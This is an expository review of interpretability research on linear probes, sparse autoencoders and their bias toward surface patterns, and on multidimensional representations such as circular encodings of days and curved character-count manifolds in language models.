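Another approach is to write examples in which the clues are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to read three labels: whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, such as a booking. The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. On 920 test queries, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0% of the time. A classifier that used only counts of words and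 word pairs reached 83.3%, so most of this success could have come from the wording.

The researchers then had GPT-5 write queries with misleading wording and kept the 220 that passed checks by another language model. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, after stating that it lists 44. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is in the query. Each query misleads about one label:

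| What the classifier had to get right | Llama 3.1 8B probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Need for outside information | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Need for processing | 67.1% | 44.3% |
| Change in the world | 97.3% | 79.5% |
| All three labels, on all 220 queries | 60.5% | 38.6% |

The probes still did much better than the word counts, so they used information beyond individual words and word pairs. Classifiers based on longer strings of characters or on a separate text-embedding model did no better than the word counts. But the probes' accuracy on all three labels fell by more than 33 points, and the drops were similar for three other models.

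The label that held up best, a change in the world, is also the one most closely tied to the query's wording. The annotation rules define it by the explicit verbs in the query, so "find a hotel" doesn't count even if the user intends to book one. The cause of the errors on the other two labels is unclear from accuracy alone. The probes may have learned surface clues, or the model itself may have misunderstood the queries, in which case an accurate probe would reproduce the model's mistake.

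Choo and colleagues also asked Llama to name the three labels itself, giving it the written rules and four examples. It got all three right on 68.0% of the 920 ordinary queries. On 29.6% of them, the probes were right and Llama's answer was wrong, and the reverse happened on 3.6%. The probes were trained on 1,600 queries labelled using the researchers' definitions, while Llama had only the prompt, so the gap does not establish that Llama has the information and fails to express it. The researchers acknowledge that the two tests give different kinds of access to the model. They also did not intervene on the activations or test whether the models use this information when choosing a tool.

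## Do sparse autoencoders find abstract concepts or mostly surface patterns?

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so researchers can use them without first agreeing on how to define an abstract concept. The features an autoencoder learns depend on its training loss, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity but doesn't measure whether a feature is meaningful. Large autoencoders learn some abstract features, including ones that respond to the same concept in several languages and in pictures. But surface patterns are also common, and in one random sample of 1,000 features, only 17% passed a test for high-level concepts.

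### Why the loss favours strong features

Suppose an activation contains a single feature of size m along a direction of length 1, and the dictionary has an entry pointing exactly that way. If the entry's activity is a, which cannot be negative, the loss is

(m − a)² + λa

The slope of this expression is −2(m − a) + λ, which is zero at

a = m − λ/2

If m is below λ/2, the slope is positive for every allowed a, so the best choice is a = 0. With λ = 1, a feature of size 3 shrinks to 2.5 and one of size 0.4 drops to 0, an effect called shrinkage. Each time the feature occurs, having the entry lowers the loss by (m − λ/2)², which is 6.25 for a feature of size 3 and only 0.04 for one of size 0.7.

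How much this matters depends on the scale of the activations. Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5 after rescaling Claude 3 Sonnet's activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. An isolated feature would then need a size above 2.5. Anthropic has not published the number of dimensions. If it were 4,096, a typical activation would have length 64, and a feature with 4% of that length would exceed the threshold.

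Several later designs avoid shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty, keeps the K largest activities and sets the rest to zero, so a feature of size 3 can stay at 3. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more entries than others. JumpReLU autoencoders zero every activity below a learned threshold and leave larger ones unchanged. Their penalty depends on the number of active entries rather than their size. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether an entry is active and how active it is.

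All of these designs still limit how many entries the dictionary has and how many can be active at once. If a feature of size m is present on a share p of tokens, leaving it out of the dictionary adds p(1 − p)m² to the average squared error, because the fixed offset d₀ can absorb the feature's average. Omitting a feature of size 3 on 1% of tokens adds about 0.09, while omitting a feature of size 0.4 on half of all tokens adds 0.04. The same quantity determines how much variance a feature explains, so any bias towards simple features in the network's own activations carries over to the dictionary.

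By this argument, a sparse autoencoder should keep an abstract feature with a strong direction of its own as easily as a feature for a single word. A bias towards surface patterns follows only if abstract features are weaker at each token or spread over more directions.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse the case of spreading. They model the activation on a piece of written reasoning as

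h = c·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g is a random vector of length about 1, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The random part stands for everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and another, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. Even with a perfect dictionary, the penalty shrinks each of the k − 1 small components separately. The expected squared size of what remains is at most

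b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

If λ = 1 and both parts have size 3, the autoencoder shrinks the cue to 2.5, which preserves 69% of its squared size. If the other part is spread over 100 directions, each component is typically around 0.3, and at most 12% of the squared size survives. With 400 directions, less than 0.1% survives. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, so removing shrinkage does not solve this problem.

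However, part of this conclusion follows from the model's assumption that the cue has a direction while reasoning contributes only variation. If all backtracking shared a direction that did not depend on wording, that direction would be as easy to keep as the cue. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for experiments, not as a description of how autoencoders train.

### Abstract features in large dictionaries

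Some dictionary features respond to a concept in forms that share no words, which is hard to explain by a surface pattern. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on activations from text, yet the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge. Another feature responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, which have little in common except that they take people from one place to another.

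To check four such features, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations of each matched a written description. It rated all the inputs that strongly activated a feature as good matches. Inputs that activated a feature weakly matched less closely, and for the bridge feature they included other bridges and monuments. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, and say they are not representative. They also found features for deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, but warn that a model can represent the concept of lying without actually lying.

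Some features in Anthropic's 2025 circuit work respond to the same concept in more than one language. That work traces a model's computation from one dictionary feature to the next, using a design related to the sparse autoencoder that predicts a later layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reproduce some of these features with texts that activate them. A feature for the Byzantine Empire responds to the name, to an English passage about the Blues and Greens (rival factions in Constantinople), to a French text about "l'empire d'Orient" and to a Spanish one about an "emperador romano de Oriente". The same list includes a feature for words ending in "it", so one dictionary can hold both abstract concepts and surface patterns.

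A feature with a clear English description may respond to only some expressions of the concept described. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a feature in Gemma 2 9B that an automatic method had described as mentions of living rooms. On English sentences, it detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded more to English than to any of them, and not at all to French.

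A feature can also be abstract because it reflects what the model is doing rather than what the text is about. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features of both kinds in Gemma 2 2B. One task shows the model a sequence of random words, repeats part of it, and asks for the word that followed that part the first time. A feature that recurs across such prompts can't depend on particular words, although it might respond to the format of the prompt. They found only four or five features for this task, depending on the autoencoder, compared with thousands involved in recalling which country a city is in.

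They then removed each feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few features pushed the output in the same direction every time, although a feature that stands for a fixed concept might be expected to. The features for facts usually had effects spread over several directions, and those for copying and rule-following had effects with little common structure, as one would expect if the output depends on which word is being copied. A researcher who describes features only by the tokens they favour could therefore miss the most abstract ones.

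### Reasoning features that respond to words

Features that detect reasoning are hard to distinguish from features that detect surface patterns, because written reasoning has a recognisable style. Ma and colleagues tested features that other researchers would have called reasoning features. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they ranked all dictionary features by how much more strongly each one responded to worked solutions than to ordinary web text, and kept the top 100.

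For each feature, the researchers found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. The researchers counted effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and used whichever insertion method worked best. In the 14 combinations they describe in most detail, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

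They then examined 248 features that had not responded to inserted words. They had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, guess what each feature detected and try to write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the feature strongly, and paraphrases of reasoning passages that barely activated it. None of the 248 features passed this test, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

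The standard was very strict, because the search for counterexamples could run for ten rounds and stopped once it had found three of each kind. A feature that detected reasoning well but imperfectly would probably have failed. The candidates were also chosen by comparing worked solutions with web text, which differ in style as well as in reasoning. A labelled probe trained to separate the two could have learned the same cues. The experiment therefore shows that comparing two kinds of text is a poor way to find a reasoning feature, and gives weaker evidence that the dictionaries contain none. Ma and colleagues leave open that reasoning may be spread over many features or stored nonlinearly.

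### Rewarding features that persist

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute the surface patterns to how autoencoders process text. Standard training shuffles tokens and handles each one separately, so it doesn't use the fact that a passage's topic lasts for many tokens while grammatical details change from word to word. One feature they cite as typical, from a public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, detects "The" at the start of a sentence. They think it more likely that the method misses the model's abstract concepts than that the model has none.

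Their temporal autoencoder reserves 20% of the dictionary for high-level features. These must rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own, and the remaining entries add what is missing. An extra loss term applies only to the high-level part. If z is the list of high-level activities at one token and z′ the list at the previous token of the same text, the term is

−log [ exp(s(z, z′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, z′ⱼ)) ]

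where s is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over the previous tokens of all texts in the batch, including z′ itself. (The full loss also includes the same term with the two tokens' roles reversed.) The term is small when neighbouring tokens have similar high-level activities and tokens from different texts do not. Without the comparison to other texts, the autoencoder could satisfy it with features that never change.

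Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For tokens from exam questions, they then used probes on the dictionary features to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal autoencoder did clearly better than two standard designs at predicting the subject and the question, and about as well at predicting part of speech. It also reconstructed Gemma's activations nearly as well, explaining 75% of the variance compared with 75% and 76% for the others.

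Neither standard design has the kind of activity penalty that causes shrinkage, which supports the view that shrinkage is not the main cause of surface bias. But the result is partly expected, because a loss that makes tokens from the same text look alike should make it easier to tell which text a token came from. One variant compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour. On Pythia-160M, the score for identifying the question rose by 0.11, the score for part of speech fell by 0.10, and the score for subject hardly changed.

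Persistence is also different from abstraction. The format of a legal document persists for pages, but a few surface clues reveal it. A change of plan is abstract but may take up only one sentence. Temporal training should favour persistent features whether or not they are abstract, and may do little for abstract features that appear only briefly.

### Encoding passages instead of tokens

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) change the unit that the autoencoder encodes. To see why this could help, suppose a topic contributes a feature of size 0.4 to each of 128 tokens, and one word contributes a feature of size 3 to a single token. At that token, the word's feature is much larger. In the average over all 128 tokens, the topic's feature still has size 0.4, while the word's feature shrinks to 3/128, or about 0.02.

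They cut documents from the Pile, a large collection of text, into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The language model, Qwen3.5-9B, processed each chunk separately. They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on activations from layer 21:

| Autoencoder | Input | What it must predict |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | One token's activation | The same activation |
| Temporal | One token's activation | The same activation, with similar features at neighbouring tokens |
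| Mean-Chunk | Average over a chunk | The same average |
| Cross-Chunk | Average over a chunk | The average over another chunk of the same document |
| Joint-Chunk | Average over a chunk | Both averages |

All had 65,536 entries, used an average of 128 at a time and were trained on the same billion tokens. Cross-Chunk goes further than averaging because its input contains no information about the exact wording of the other chunk, so only what the two chunks share can help with the prediction.

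To count high-level features, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 entries at random from each dictionary. For each entry, a judge who did not know which autoencoder it came from read ten texts from different documents that activated it strongly. An entry passed if at least six of the texts shared a concept or function and no rule about surface form was enough to explain the pattern. The pass rate was 17.2% for BatchTopK and 34.8% for Mean-Chunk. Temporal did no better than BatchTopK, at 16.8%, so its advantage in the tests by Bhalla and colleagues did not appear in this test.

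The judge was a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. With 1,000 entries per dictionary, random sampling error is about three percentage points, but this doesn't include mistakes by the judge. The test may also put token-level features at a disadvantage, because the judge did not see the activation values and a concept expressed in one sentence is harder to spot in a longer text than a topic that runs through all of it. An entry also failed if the judge found no pattern at all, so the 17.2% pass rate doesn't mean that the other 82.8% of entries are surface patterns.

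Another test measured whether the features connect passages on the same subject. Given one chunk, the task was to find another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks had almost no words in common. The right chunk was among the top five for 77.0% of queries with Cross-Chunk and 64.1% with Temporal, the better of the two token-level designs, compared with less than 1% for guessing. Both sets of features therefore carry information beyond shared words, but Cross-Chunk has an advantage because it was trained to predict one passage from another in the same document.

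Averaging alone did not help with every task. Wang and colleagues also represented research papers from eight fields by their dictionary features and measured how often a paper's nearest neighbours belonged to the same field. The share was 66.7% for BatchTopK, 66.6% for Mean-Chunk and 70.6% for Cross-Chunk.

The autoencoders differed most in a test of backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote passages containing backtracking and four other kinds of reasoning. For each autoencoder, the researchers chose the feature that best detected backtracking and set a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. DeepSeek V4 Pro then rewrote 100 other passages to remove familiar cues such as "wait" while still describing a change of plan. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the rewritten passages. The features from BatchTopK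 and Temporal detected under 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate allowed by the cutoff.

This comparison was harder for some autoencoders than for others. According to an appendix, the rewriting removed the words that had most activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, but not those that had most activated the Mean-Chunk features. On the original passages, Temporal had the highest average detection rate over the five kinds of reasoning. The token-level features therefore relied heavily on particular words, but the test cannot show how well Mean-Chunk would perform without the words that most activate its features.

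The researchers also combined the results for the five kinds of reasoning into one score. It averages how often a feature is active on reasoning without cue words and how often it stays inactive on cue words without reasoning. A feature that was never active would score 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, while three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. The chunk-level features are therefore better at detecting reasoning, but still far from reliable.

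Averaging also removes most differences between individual tokens. A chunk-level feature can show that a 128-token passage contains a change of plan, but not at which word the plan changes. Mean-Chunk explained about 94% of the variance in its targets, but those targets were averages, so the figure doesn't account for the variation lost in averaging.

### Comparison with labelled probes

If autoencoders separate activations into the concepts a model uses, a few dictionary features should be enough to detect many properties of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a tweet is happy and whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they picked the dictionary features that differed most between positive and negative training examples and trained a linear probe on those features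 alone. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, applied to the original activations.

Choosing the best method by test results would favour whichever side had more methods to try. The study therefore chose the best method for each task using separate validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with the autoencoder probes added. With enough data, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes slightly lowered average test performance. They also brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or one answer was rare. When the training data contained wrong labels, logistic regression did at least as well as the autoencoder probes. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, the autoencoder probes were often worse.

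The researchers compared eight sparse autoencoder designs that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024, including several that avoid shrinkage. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

A property can be spread over a whole text, so probing a single token might put autoencoders at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes that used each autoencoder feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. These beat the single-token methods on 19.6% of 60 tasks, up from 2.2% in the earlier comparison. The figure fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes combine tokens too.

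In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for a more abstract label, whether a user intends harm. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect this intent and included prompts with misleading wording. Some harmful requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request and asked only how many words it contained. The final test used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the probes' training data.

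Linear probes on the original activations were almost perfect, even in the final test. A single dictionary feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together fit it and worked on similar new examples, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed about half the gap.

The researchers also trained ordinary linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. This comparison is especially informative because it doesn't limit the number of features. These probes, too, did significantly worse on unfamiliar examples than probes trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent, or at least made it harder for a linear probe to use. This doesn't show that surface information survived any better, because the researchers didn't run the same comparison for a surface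 feature.

The team concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and made research on them a lower priority. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed part of the reasoning. He argued that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers should depend on few concepts, not whether the autoencoder found the right ones. Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result, but that a large gap suggests the autoencoders failed to find the right concept, either because they work badly or because the model does not represent harmful intent as a single concept.

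### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Peng and colleagues accept these negative results but argue that they come from using autoencoders for the wrong task. In each case, the researcher names a concept in advance, then tries to detect it or use it to change the model's behaviour. Labelled probes are designed for that task, and an autoencoder's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activation it came from. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts the researcher could not have specified beforehand, such as what makes people click on a headline. They add that autoencoders may still become competitive on known concepts, where some newer results are more positive.

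A 2025 study by Movva and colleagues used dictionary features to propose explanations. One feature, for protest and dissent, responds to a headline about silence as a form of protest and to another about why people in Mexico are taking to the streets. A dictionary for speeches in the US Congress contains a feature for criticism of inaction, which responds to both "Doing nothing is the worst thing Congress can do" and a complaint about kicking the can down the road. The same dictionary also contains a feature for people named Katie or Kathryn.

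Bhalla and colleagues used their temporal autoencoder and a standard one to compare the answers that human raters chose and rejected in a dataset meant to make chatbots harmless. The standard autoencoder mostly pointed to unrelated topics, such as bicycle parts. The temporal autoencoder showed that rejected answers contained more violence and crime, as expected, but also more formal language, quotations and transition words. The raters often had to choose between a long harmful answer and a short irrelevant one, and preferred the short one. A chatbot trained on these choices could learn to avoid long answers as well as harmful ones.

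Surface features can also be useful, because they can expose flaws in a dataset. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, distinguishing ChatGPT's text from human text, a feature for full stops and other punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. It worked because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Another feature, which responded to ungrammatical sentences, helped the researchers find many wrong labels in a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. They later found both problems with ordinary logistic regression too. The autoencoder's advantage was mainly convenience, because its features already had descriptions and it offers many separate candidates, while a probe gives only one direction.

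A dictionary can be useful for this purpose even if most of its features aren't abstract. If 17.2% of the 65,536 entries in Wang and colleagues' BatchTopK dictionary express high-level concepts, that gives about 11,000 candidates. Each needs a separate test because its description may be too broad, as with the living rooms. The model may still represent a concept even if a search finds no feature for it. The linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, although no single dictionary feature could.

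## Can a network use a variable that no single direction captures?

When an autoencoder has no single feature for a concept, it may have missed one. A stronger claim is that some latent variables cannot be represented by a single direction, so even a perfect autoencoder would split them across several features.

The answer is yes, in a narrow sense. A single direction can't provide everything a model might need from a continuous variable, and language models represent some variables, such as the day of the week, on circles and curves that span several dimensions. Linear probes can still read most of the known examples, and the exceptions come from small recurrent networks.

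### One direction and two competing words

One argument for the stronger claim starts with a hypothetical set of "ideally interpretable" features, which describe the process that produced the training text as clearly as a human reader could wish. The question is whether a model could give each of these features a direction. In the main example, many writers describe different days, mentioning how fast the ice cream melted or how many layers people wore, and all of them finish the sentence "The temperature that day was" with "cold", "mild" or "hot". The day's average temperature is a latent variable that determines how often they choose each word.

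In a transformer with a single layer, only a weighted sum lies between that layer's activation and the output. The sum gives each token a score, called a logit, and the model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. A dictionary feature with activity a adds a·l_t to the logit of token t, where l_t is fixed. If c_t is the contribution of everything else, the ratio of the probabilities of two tokens t and u is

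P(t) / P(u) = exp[(l_t − l_u)a + (c_t − c_u)]

The exponent is linear in a, so as the feature grows, the ratio can only rise, only fall or stay the same. A yes-or-no feature, such as "the text has just closed a paragraph of HTML", doesn't have this problem because it needs only one set of probabilities, and fixed contributions can produce any set.

Temperature turns out to be a weak example of the limit. Give "cold", "mild" and "hot" the logits 0, a − 1 and 2a − 4:

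| Activity a | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 4 | 1% | 27% | 72% |

The probability of "mild" rises and then falls, even though the ratio between any two words' probabilities moves in only one direction. The constants −1 and −4 make this possible. Without them, the word with the largest l_t would be the most likely at every positive value of a. Temperature would break the limit only if one of these ratios reversed direction, for instance if "cold" became more likely relative to "mild" again on the hottest days.

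A single feature that rises with temperature isn't enough for a one-layer model to choose between "pleasant" and "unpleasant" at the end of a sentence, when both extremes of temperature are unpleasant. The logarithm of P(pleasant)/P(unpleasant) has to be negative on cold days, positive on mild days and negative on hot days. But it is a linear function of the feature's activity, so if it is negative on cold and hot days, it is also negative on mild days. A direction for mildness would solve this task but could not distinguish hot from cold. A one-layer model that has to complete both this sentence and one that depends on whether the day is hot or cold therefore needs at least two directions.

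Two are enough here. Let T run from −1 (cold) to 1 (hot), and give the model one feature with activity ReLU(T) and another with activity ReLU(−T). The formula

log[P(pleasant) / P(unpleasant)] = 2 − 4 ReLU(T) − 4 ReLU(−T)

makes "pleasant" 88% likely at T = 0 and 12% likely at either extreme. The original argument's worry is that a more complicated relation between variable and words would take more of these pieces, until each one is just a tool for fitting a function over a small range. Someone who found only one piece would misjudge its role. But the two pieces in this example are easy to describe, as "warmer than mild" and "colder than mild", so a variable that needs several directions isn't necessarily unreadable.

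Later layers can remove the limit. If a network stores T along one direction in an early layer, the ReLU units of the next layer can compute ReLU(T) and ReLU(−T), and with enough units they can approximate any continuous effect of T on the output. The limit therefore applies only near the end of a network. It also depends on ignoring the normalisation step before the output, which rescales the activation and can turn the straight lines into curves. If the argument is right, shallow models may need more features per variable than deep ones, which would make them harder to interpret than their size suggests.

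### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features of real language models that need more than one dimension. Since any two features can be written side by side as a pair, they needed a definition that excludes mere pairs. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

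- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place might be roughly like this.
- The feature is a mixture of two cases that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions. A separate direction for each breed of dog would qualify.

A feature that no rotation and shift can split is irreducible.

Suppose a model places the four seasons, all equally common, on a circle at the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). This representation is reducible, meaning it can be split into independent features. Rotating it by 45 degrees turns the points into the corners of an upright square, whose two coordinates are independent yes-or-no features. Seven days on a circle can't be split this way, because independent coordinates would put the points on a complete grid. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a grid on a circle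 can have at most four points.

The mixture condition is harder to apply strictly, because any two of the seven points lie on a line, so one dimension is always enough to capture two days. Engels and colleagues therefore use two scores that measure matters of degree. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and the second is the largest share of inputs that any single projection places close to zero.

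To find candidate variables, the researchers grouped the entries of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three groups had circular arrangements, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. Among 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

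They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 questions about days correctly and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. At the token that names the starting day, the researchers trained a linear probe with two outputs to predict

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α is the number of the day. They replaced the day's point on the circle with another day's point and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the point to arbitrary places in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" also landed between the days, on the side of Sunday.

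At layer 8 of Mistral, where the researchers found it, the autoencoder's circle worked nearly as well as a circle fitted directly to that layer's activations. The autoencoder's circle also worked at layer 6, where the fitted circle had almost no effect, so in this case the autoencoder found the more robust plane, even though it used no labels.

Engels and colleagues stress that a circle in a plane is still linear in one important sense, because both of its coordinates are weighted sums of the units. A probe can also pick out any one day. On a circle of radius 1, Wednesday lies at 1 along its own direction and its neighbours lie at about 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates it. No single direction, however, can place all seven days in their order around the week. A researcher who trained a separate probe for each day would get good scores on all seven and could still miss the arrangement that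 the model uses for counting.

The researchers found few other multidimensional features they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions or whether their method is too weak to find them. Their definition of an irreducible feature depends only on statistics, so a feature that meets it may have no role in the computation. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, about as many as it would get by guessing.

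### Why the statistics of language produce curves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation that would account for circles even in models that make no use of them. They begin with word embeddings, which assign one fixed list of numbers to each word and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. To a good approximation, such a model learns the main patterns in the table

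M_ij = log[P_ij / (P_i P_j)]

where P_ij is how often words i and j occur together and P_i is how often word i occurs at all. For months, they found that this quantity depends almost entirely on the time between the two months. March relates to April much as October relates to November.

A table with this symmetry has waves as its main patterns. If x is the time of year, scaled to run from −1 to 1, the embedding of a month has the coordinates

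a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, aₙ is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where a larger σ means co-occurrence falls more slowly. The first two coordinates form a circle, and the rest add ripples. With σ = 1, the first pair of coordinates has 3.7 times the variance of the second pair. Years don't wrap around, so their curve is open, but it ripples in the same way. The predicted shapes closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

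A linear probe can read the variable despite the curvature, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues decoded the year from the embeddings more precisely as they gave the probe more of the higher frequencies. The higher-frequency waves have lower amplitudes, so recovering exact values depends on directions with little variance.

The circle also remained when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. They explain that the time of year affects many other words, and that these words determine the months' positions. The circle therefore reflects a latent variable behind much of the text instead of a few phrases that list the months. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) reach a compatible result from a more general theory, in which the angle between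 two activations can reflect the length of the shortest path along the curve between two values.

### Counting characters on a curve

A model may represent a variable along a curve because the curve helps its computation. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not the layout, so it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the permitted width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

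When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. Yet a linear probe after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which by the usual standard would be enough to conclude that a single direction captures it. The researchers call such a curve a manifold, a shape on which one can move smoothly from value to value. Ten dictionary features covered the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one was active at around 35 to 55 characters and the next at around 45 to 65.

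Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension isn't enough, one of which is resolution. If 150 counts lay along a single direction, spaced far enough apart to withstand noise, their vectors would need an enormous range of lengths, which the model's normalisation steps work against. On a curve, the vectors can all have similar lengths and still be far enough apart.

The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. Attention compares two activations by an inner product, after multiplying each by learned weights. If the count i and the width k were single numbers, the product would be a multiple of ik, which simply grows with both. If they are angles θ_i and θ_k on a circle, the weights can rotate one of them by a fixed angle ε, and the product becomes

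cos(θ_i + ε − θ_k)

This peaks when the count is a particular amount below the width, whatever the width is. The researchers found attention heads that do this with the model's real, more complicated curves. A single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together covered the whole range.

Removing the six dimensions in an early layer greatly increased the model's prediction error at line breaks but had little effect elsewhere. In one prompt, the line already had 42 of its 50 characters and the next word was "aluminum", which would not fit. Replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, in these six dimensions only, changed whether the model broke the line.

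The researchers had first tried probes and interventions without a dictionary and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of a token's position and the line width. They learned which variables to look for from the dictionary features, and could then describe the computation more simply with the curve than with the separate features. They warn that this second step takes a lot of work and is best suited to variables that a researcher can already assign numbers to, such as counts.

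### What autoencoders do with a curve

Temperature, the example used earlier for one-layer models, also forms a curve in a real model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote sentences that differed mainly in one continuous variable and examined layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They found smooth curves or surfaces for temperature, age, dates and colours. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for one value to the average for another, the model's output changed smoothly, for example in how it described a temperature in words.

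An autoencoder could handle such a curve in two ways. It could use a few entries that together span the space around the curve and are active on all of it, or it could use many entries that each cover a short stretch. The activity penalty from the previous section favours short stretches. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and a point falls halfway between two dictionary directions that are 2φ apart. Rebuilding it exactly takes a total activity of

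1 / cos φ

With four evenly spaced entries, φ is 45 degrees and the total is 1.41. With 24, the total is 1.009. Each extra entry lowers the penalty by less than the one before.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this happen when they trained autoencoders on points from a circle. They worry that common curves could use up entries that would otherwise go to rare features. In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n entries reduce the loss on a feature to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary with N entries discovers grows only as

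N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large finds about 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a curve, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. But nobody knows α and β for real models. When the toy points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders soon stopped improving with extra entries. The circles in GPT-2 do vary in this way, so the problem may not arise in practice.

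In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared five autoencoder designs, and all five needed many more entries to represent each curve than the curve has dimensions. What they learned fell between the two clean solutions, with some entries tied to short stretches of a curve and others redundant. For calendar years, most designs learned some features that respond to the last digit, and so recur every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. These features are understandable, but no single one represents the year. Two dictionaries could also divide the same curve at different places and describe it equally well.

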